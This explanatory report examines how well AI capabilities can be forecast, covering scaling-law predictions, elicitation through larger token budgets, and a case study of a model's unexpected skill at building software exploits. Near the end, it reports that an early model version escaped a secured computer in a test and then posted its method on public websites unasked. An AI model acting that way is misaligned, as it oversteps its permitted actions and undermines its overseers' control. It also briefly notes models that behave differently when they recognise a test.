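Arora and Goyal start from the scaling law and treat each passage of text as requiring a random handful of skills. They assume that a model's comprehension failures track its avoidable loss. If a tenfold increase in scale halves that loss, the larger model should handle pairs of skills at least as well as the smaller one handled single skills. Another tenfold increase should do the same for sets of four. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for a training text to contain most of them, so the model must be able to combine skills in ways it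 has never seen. Arora and Goyal expect this ability to develop gradually and prefer the term "slow emergence". Their theory cannot be used to predict how fast the loss will fall within a specialized field such as finance or mathematics, and a developer worried about one dangerous skill would need that kind of forecast.

*Skill-Mix* (2023) tested the prediction by asking models for short texts that show several named skills at once on a given topic. Its calculation implies that more than a third of GPT-4's successes with five or six skills used combinations absent from its training text. The margin is thin, because GPT-4 got full marks on about 12% of the five-skill tasks when the most common skills were excluded, and a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), estimates that 11% of such combinations would appear in training. *Skill-Mix*'s calculation also assumes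 that skills occur independently of one another in the training text.

Other theories predict a sudden change. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model which can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. As compute grows, more pairs of skills become linked, and past a threshold most skills belong to one connected network, so the model can suddenly combine nearly any two. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, finds a similar effect in simplified, linear networks, where a single new fact that links two bodies of knowledge can make many inferences possible at once. Neither result shows that a large language model behaves this way, but both differ from Arora and Goyal's on how much warning to expect.

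The best evidence from real models gives some reason for optimism. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through their first trillion tokens of training. They tested the models on 91 small tasks, some of which combine others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models first reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it came before at least one of them, so the parts that seem natural to a researcher are not always the ones the model needs. The tasks were also very simple, and the researchers knew their parts because they had designed them.

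### The same model can do more with more effort

The skills a tester measures also depend on how hard the tester tries to bring them out. One way is to let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It let the models read and write many more tokens on each problem and resubmit their answers.

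| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

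The gains on the two software benchmarks were small mostly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget some 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it wasn't.

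Cybersecurity tests show larger effects. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reported that models failed about 8% of the institute's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. The average run with the larger budget cost about $10, which a capable attacker could easily afford. A later AISI article, *More compute, more capability*, estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, leading models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours, though this is partly an extrapolation because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so testing with a fixed budget can also make progress look slower than it is.

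Further training can raise scores too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results for about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Models straight out of pretraining were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics and following instructions. For a given amount of compute, this top-2% threshold stayed nearly constant over time on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics. Better pretraining data may explain some of the rise, because the comparison fixes only the amount of compute. Still, an estimate of the mathematical ceiling of a 10²⁴-FLOP model based on the models available in early 2024 would have been too low.

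Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings them out is an open question. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that the original model catches up with its reinforcement-trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, reporting that training on simple sub-tasks let models build chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning can each do either, so knowing which method was used doesn't settle the question. The answer matters to testers because sampling the original model many times could in principle reveal a hidden ability, but not one that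 later training has yet to create.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers should try about as hard as a motivated bad actor would. It adds that there is always some way to improve a model's performance and that nobody knows how much effort is enough. If someone discovers a better technique after a model is widely released, its safeguards may turn out to be too weak.

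### Failure proves less than success

A few clear successes are enough to show that a model can do a task. The tester must rule out luck and memorized answers, and McFadyen's team counted a task as within a model's reach only if it solved it in at least two of five attempts. Failures prove much less. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1%. Even that applies to one kind of task, with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. (A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test makes failure weaker evidence still.)

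AISI's cyber exercise The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete it with a larger budget.

Tests can also be too easy, which leaves the upper limit of a model's ability unknown. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with the small budget, so the institute could not tell how long a task had to be before they would start to fail.

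There are also far more tasks than anyone could test. At one test a second, checking 400 trillion sets of four skills would take about 13 million years. Testers have to choose, and they naturally choose abilities they have already thought of. Nolfi separates predicting which abilities a particular model will have from predicting the full set that language models could ever have. He suggests that the full set is limited to abilities humans have, because people wrote the training text and human abilities are enough to understand it. This is some reassurance about what tests might miss, but he does not extend the limit to systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Training for today's reasoning models also includes trial and error, through reinforcement learning, so the argument is less reassuring about them. It is also not very reassuring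 about misuse, since humans already know how to do many dangerous things.

### Dangerous skills as by-products

Models are harder to test because learning rarely produces only the abilities a developer wanted. Nolfi describes robots that learned to handle objects dexterously because their training rewarded them for solving a Rubik's cube. In another experiment, robots selected only for finding food developed a way of signalling to one another. He argues that skills learned indirectly also tend to work well together, because each is useful only to the extent that it fits with the rest.

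A few general abilities seem to account for language models' scores on many different tasks. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, which traced the differences in scores to three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A 2025 analysis of 60 models on 44 tasks found eight factors. These patterns don't prove that training in one skill improves another, since a model with more compute and better data may simply improve at everything. The reinforcement-learning result in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* is more direct evidence, because the model was trained only on the simple sub-tasks and became able to solve tasks that combined them.

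When two skills rely on the same underlying abilities, a developer may be unable to improve the wanted one without also improving the dangerous one. For example, training a model to write software may also make it better at breaking into software. This overlap could make forecasting easier, since a model that is improving at everything is probably improving at dangerous tasks too, but it also makes a particular ability harder to keep out.

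### What better measurement could fix

Better measurement could remove most of the confusion that scoring causes. Testers can record the probability of the correct answer, which follows compute closely, alongside the score. They can also reduce the errors from too little elicitation by reporting scores over a range of budgets, as AISI recommends. This takes more testing, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each, and AISI is still looking for ways to predict the results of long runs from short ones. Even then, tests can't include techniques that are invented later.

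Measurement could help predict combined skills when testers know the component skills. Liu's team predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop by measuring how similar the tasks' representations were inside the network, with an average error of about 11 percentage points. The error rose to 24 points when they used only the simple tasks. But nobody has a complete list of the component skills for a task such as planning a long cyberattack.

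Even with better measurement, there would still be infinitely many possible tasks, and repeated failures would not prove that a model lacks an ability. Broader testing would find the by-products of training sooner, but training would still produce them. Better measurement also could not remove the element of luck that Zhao and colleagues found in training.

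## How well can capabilities be predicted before a model is trained?

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model. A training run that large is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted methods that would behave predictably at every scale. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes forecasts of the model's final loss and of how often it would write a correct program.

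### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

For the loss, OpenAI used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to the final losses of small models trained by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss closely matched the forecast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data.

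Over such a distance, c makes a real difference to the forecast. Suppose c is 1, a small model has a loss of 2, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above c. The loss falls to 1.8 after the first increase and to 1.41 after the fourth. Someone who left out c would see the loss fall by 10% at the first step, expect the same percentage fall at every later step, and forecast 1.31 after the fourth.

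The programming forecast used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed the formula

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

where E means the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm of a pass rate below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. It reaches zero only if every attempt at every problem succeeds. With invented numbers, taking k as 0.2, the formula works like this:

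| Training compute | Average of −log(pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of the large model's | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.45 | 23% |
| 1/10 | 0.92 | 40% |
| The large model's | 0.58 | 56% |

The logarithm makes early progress visible, because a rise in the success rate on one problem from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI graphed, was very accurate. The others were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

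OpenAI recorded these forecasts in advance, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the 15 missing problems are the ones most like a new dangerous ability, because the smaller models solved them too rarely for anyone to measure a trend. OpenAI suspected that the formula also held for these problems but could not check. It also forecast averages over groups of problems rather than single problems, because performance on a single problem sometimes got worse with scale.

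OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision at the time, even when the outcome suggests otherwise. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a further drop, but GPT-4's accuracy rose.

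Outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-4 forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar formula on the open Pythia models. It used models trained with less compute to predict the largest model's pass rate on school mathematics problems. That model has 12 billion parameters. The forecasts were reliable only if at least one of the models used to make them had about 1/100 or more of the target's compute. The error then settled at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves 5% of problems, that would mean a forecast of between about 4% and 7%.

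This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. The difference may come from OpenAI's choice of problems that small models could already solve, and from its tighter control over their training. For a single attempt at each problem, Schaeffer and colleagues had to add a constant of about 2 to the formula, which, taken literally, would cap the pass rate at e⁻², or about 14%, no matter how much compute was used. When they allowed 100 attempts, the constant fell to about zero, which removed the cap.

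### Forecasting an ability that no model has yet

Forecasters can't extrapolate from pass rates if every existing model still scores no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning weak models on the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than ordinary ones, so the ability shows up in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in still weaker models.

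They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. They then model how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k(log D)ᵅ + C

Snell and colleagues call this formula an "emergence law". Its constants k, α and C are unrelated to those in OpenAI's formulas. To forecast when an ordinary model will gain the ability, Snell's team fit the law to many fine-tuned weak models and then set D to the small number of examples that a tester would put in a prompt.

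They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version to make forecasts and the 7- and 13-billion versions to check them. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. The method gave the most warning on the MMLU exam and school mathematics, where it worked with about a quarter of the necessary compute. On tests of grammar and common sense, it needed about half.

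An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in scale. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard set of programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them on the first try. They predicted that the ability would appear when the loss was about 0.15 lower, most likely in a model with 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 would still have counted as a success in the earlier tests, but it is two-thirds of the difference in loss between the 70-billion-parameter model and one more than four times larger. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to check the forecast against.

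Predicting a capability at four times the current scale is still useful if a developer scales up in small steps. It would not have been enough for GPT-3, whose largest version was 13 times the size of the next largest. The method also needs a few hundred worked examples of the task. For a dangerous skill, the developer would have to collect examples of the harm and train a model on them. This is possible in a secure laboratory but inconvenient. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

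### Using other developers' models

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a way to make forecasts without training any models. Their *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* uses the published scores of about 100 models from many developers. The researchers reduced these scores to a few underlying factors. Within one family of models, each factor S grows with the logarithm of compute:

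S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. An S-shaped curve then converts the factors into a score on a particular task. Ruan and colleagues reported that several abilities known for emerging suddenly followed smooth curves of this kind, and that they could predict these curves from weaker models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

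However, GPT-4 already existed, and they had its scores on the simpler tests. To forecast an untrained model's performance, a developer must estimate its factors from its compute, and it can't know θ and ν for a new family until it has trained several models in that family. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their much larger collection and found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only one of them clearly rose with compute. Developers can therefore use compute to predict a fair amount about how good a model will be overall, but less about where it will be unusually strong.

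Zhang and colleagues' top-2% threshold, which stayed nearly constant on four of six benchmarks, can also be used to forecast the scores of later models. They tested this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the models from one period, usually three months, and checking whether 98% of the next period's models scored below it. On the four stable benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of 98%.

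These results provide limited evidence about larger models. The researchers compared the periods only at levels of compute that both had covered, so they were testing whether the same compute would produce about the same score a few months later. Accounting for compute also improved the forecast less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The method suits a regulator or developer who wants to know what models of a given size can currently do, but it gives little warning about what a model ten times larger could do.

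### Forecasts made during training

A developer can also try to forecast a model's final capabilities partway through training. This is too late to inform the decision to start training, but it may leave time to prepare safeguards or stop the run.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model may be able to predict the steps of a good solution before it can write one. They give the model a problem and an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and record how well the model predicts each token of the solution. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 possible "proxy metrics". They then pick the metric that extrapolates best within the early part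 of a training run and use it to forecast performance in the rest of the run.

They tested this on one model, OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has published copies saved throughout training. Using only the first 80,000 steps, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The proxy forecasts were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for those from compute. But the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one science test, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right.

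Ordinary curve-fitting has a poor record on such tasks. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolated reliably. Halving the error is therefore a real improvement, but the accuracy forecasts didn't cover hard reasoning or agentic tasks. They also followed a single model through its training, so they don't show that the method can predict a larger model's accuracy.

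Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside networks for signs that they were about to learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding where the current token last occurred and copying what came next. Earlier research had shown that before a network learns induction, it develops a component that looks back one token. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when this component formed.

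The networks learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. They formed the component in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the typical warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was in effect detecting the change as it happened. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to 20 new networks, ten with a different design and ten trained on a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

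Howe also tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, so every warning was a false alarm. Combining the component with an early sign in the network's behaviour removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the warning and the ability, so a forecast based on a fixed gap no longer worked. The ratio between the two steps was steadier. The ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came, and a rule based on this ratio was right for all five networks in a further test.

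This work is unusually careful, but it addresses a very small problem. Researchers already knew which component came before induction, but nobody knows of such a precursor for planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. A large developer also trains each big model only once, so it can't calibrate the warning on 30 copies. The networks Howe used for the main test all learned induction in the end, so the forecast concerned only when the ability would appear. Zhao and colleagues found cases where some seeds never produced the ability, which is harder to predict.

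### How the trends held up in 2026

Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend line of past results. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score rose from 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a gain close to the average of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported for the period since September 2024. At that rate, the highest score would have reached about 168 by early November 2026.

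Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, compared with a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the scale stayed the same, the record came about five months earlier than forecast. The uncertainty on earlier records was mostly two or three points either way, so measurement error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the score, which makes a fluke at a single company less likely. But five months is a modest error for a forecast of general ability, and this kind of average is still among the more predictable things about AI.

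Anthropic had seen something similar in its own models earlier in the year. In its system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model's capabilities were above the trend set by its predecessors. One model is weak evidence about whether progress has permanently sped up, because a company can get several steps of improvement at once from an unusually large increase in training compute that it may not be able to repeat for the next model.

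Developers had been able to forecast pretraining loss better than any other quantity. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure, which he calls log-perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company has since reached a loss below 0.8. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still producing gains.

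In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The steeper line falls by about 0.12 over the following nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

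This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, not to time. Under a power law, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a steeper fall over time must come from a very rapid increase in compute, a better training method, or both. OpenAI took the method and the amount of compute as given in its forecast for GPT-4, but an outsider forecasting 2026's models in 2025 would have had to guess both.

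The exact figure of seven is uncertain because the fit used few models and the turning point came from the same data as the slopes. The test text was also code from one company, so a training mixture with more or better code could lower this loss faster than the loss on other kinds of text. These limitations cast more doubt on the size and breadth of the acceleration than on whether it happened.

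### When the method changes

The forecasting methods work best when the next model is made in much the same way as the last. Developers began releasing reasoning models around the start of 2025, and forecasts based on older models underestimated their mathematical ability.

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers had a language model compare pairs of solutions to easy problems and used the differences to estimate how well each model would do on harder ones. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the estimates had about one-fifth the error of assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. But when calibrated on models from late 2024, the method badly underestimated the first reasoning models in mathematics. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.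 Hiding the written reasoning from the model that compared the solutions removed only about half of the error, so the unfamiliar style of the answers was probably not the only cause.

A change in training method doesn't raise every score equally. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in the one based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Someone tracking only this test would have concluded that progress was continuing as before.

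Model size is an even poorer guide across such a change. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the start and end of their data, the scores of the best 2% of 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge. Some of this may come from training small models on more text, which also uses more compute. But a mathematics forecast based on the early models would have been about 90 percentage points too low, even if it had used the exact size of the later ones.

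Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in ability, so predicting the loss isn't enough to predict capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in November 2026, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The gains presumably came from better post-training and from letting models work for longer. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also holds for the leading closed models, which were post-trained differently.

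A developer that keeps its method fixed can forecast loss very well and broad averages fairly well. It can sometimes forecast a particular ability, if smaller models already show traces of it or fine-tuning can bring it out early. Nobody has shown how to forecast what a new method will add.

Pachocki's own outlook has the same limits. He writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss range is precise, but it is unclear what those abilities will be or when they will appear. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and nearly three years at the previous rate.

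## Have dangerous capabilities appeared that nobody trained for?

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. It turned out to be very good at attacking software, which involves finding vulnerabilities (mistakes in a program that an attacker might be able to use) and building exploits (working attacks that use those mistakes, for example to take control of a computer). Building an exploit is usually harder than finding a vulnerability, because modern software has defences that the exploit must get past.

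### What earlier models could do

In 2023, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test GPT-4. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but it "performed poorly at building exploits". *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results for 172 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. With ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

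Other researchers found GPT-4 more capable. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of about 15 known flaws in real software, failing on only two. GPT-3.5, the open models tested and two standard security tools exploited none. The paper suggests that exploiting such flaws might be an "emergent capability" but calls for more investigation.

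Attackers were using language models well before Mythos Preview. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the models started to become useful for hacking in autumn 2025. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of Mexican taxpayer and voter records, and Amazon reported that Russian hackers had breached more than 600 firewalls with the help of AI tools.

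In March 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable released model, could write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

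A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the new model had built working Firefox exploits 181 times. It made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos Preview therefore succeeded 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6.

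In another test, Carlini's team ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash each run produced on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched targets.

Nearly all of the 181 successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so these exploits could not have taken over a user's machine. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview usually made only partial progress, though it still beat the other models. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model, improved when they were removed, apparently because it had been recognizing them as promising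 and then getting stuck.

The results on real software are harder to dismiss. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the oldest was 27 years old. Security contractors checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

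At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of these flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details and outsiders could not check most of the claims. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it can later prove it had them at the time. Carlini and colleagues also report that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, produced no exploit that worked from another computer. The model did, however, find ways for an ordinary user of a Linux machine to take full control of it.

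### How sudden was the improvement?

Most of these tests count only complete exploits, so strict scoring could explain some of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But if an exploit took ten independent steps, the success rate on each step would still have to rise substantially, from about 63% to about 97%, to produce the Firefox results.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave Claude models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows. They tested separately whether the models could trigger the patched flaw and then whether they could turn it into a working exploit. A patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, which helps attackers target computers that haven't installed it yet. Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models for the comparison.

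| Test | Model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Firefox patches | Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 18 Firefox patches | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 18 Firefox patches | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| 21 Windows patches | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| 21 Windows patches | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

The public models had nearly matched Mythos Preview at triggering flaws, but not at exploiting them. On Windows, Opus 4.8 built several of the parts needed for an exploit but failed to combine them. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each on average.

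*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on ExploitBench, a finer-grained test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test covers 41 past flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it divides building an exploit into 16 separate achievements. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the program's internal sandbox. Mythos Preview gained full control using 21 of the 41 flaws, which no other model managed even once with the same software and budget. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

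Partial credit therefore revealed earlier progress but did not remove the gap. The improvement looks less abrupt in another test by Cheng and colleagues, which measured how much money models stole in simulated attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Mythos Preview stole about $35 million, around 75% more than the next-best model. The amount stolen had already been growing exponentially from one Claude model to the next, and Mythos Preview roughly continued the trend of the latest models.

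### What was trained, and what was expected?

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's skill at breaking into software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and they point out that the same improvements make it better at fixing flaws. The skill was a by-product of improvements that Anthropic was deliberately pursuing, since it sells Claude as a tool for programmers.

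Outsiders cannot check this account, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. The data include text from the public internet, where security researchers describe many past attacks. When Carlini's team asked Mythos Preview to exploit old Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions. The model also found flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have memorized, but it could have learned the general techniques from published examples. Carlini and colleagues say that most of its techniques were well known, and that most human attackers also reuse known methods.

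Anthropic had been testing its models for hacking ability, so it had foreseen this kind of danger, but it was less prepared for how much Mythos Preview would improve. In CyberGym, one of its regular tests, a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, a gain that would not have led Anthropic to expect success at writing Firefox exploits to rise from under 1% to 72%.

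The trend was also visible outside the company. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anyone following these figures would have expected models to be better at cyberattacks by spring 2026, but would have underestimated how much better.

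Carlini also warned publicly, at a security conference in March 2026, that current language models were probably the most significant thing to happen in security since the internet, and he asked the audience to help. But some Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the talk is weak evidence of what people expected before the model existed.

Anthropic noticed early in training that the model would probably have very strong general abilities. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model for signs of misbehaviour before giving its own staff wide access. Even so, Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it began using them. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without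 being asked.

According to the system card, Anthropic's models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before by the time of Mythos Preview, depending on where the company separates the earlier trend from the later one. Anthropic attributes the gains it can explain to advances by its human researchers, but it doesn't describe those advances publicly. Even the company may not have known which skills they would improve most.

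### Independent tests and the first rivals

In its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which is a more modest gain than the number of completed attacks suggests.

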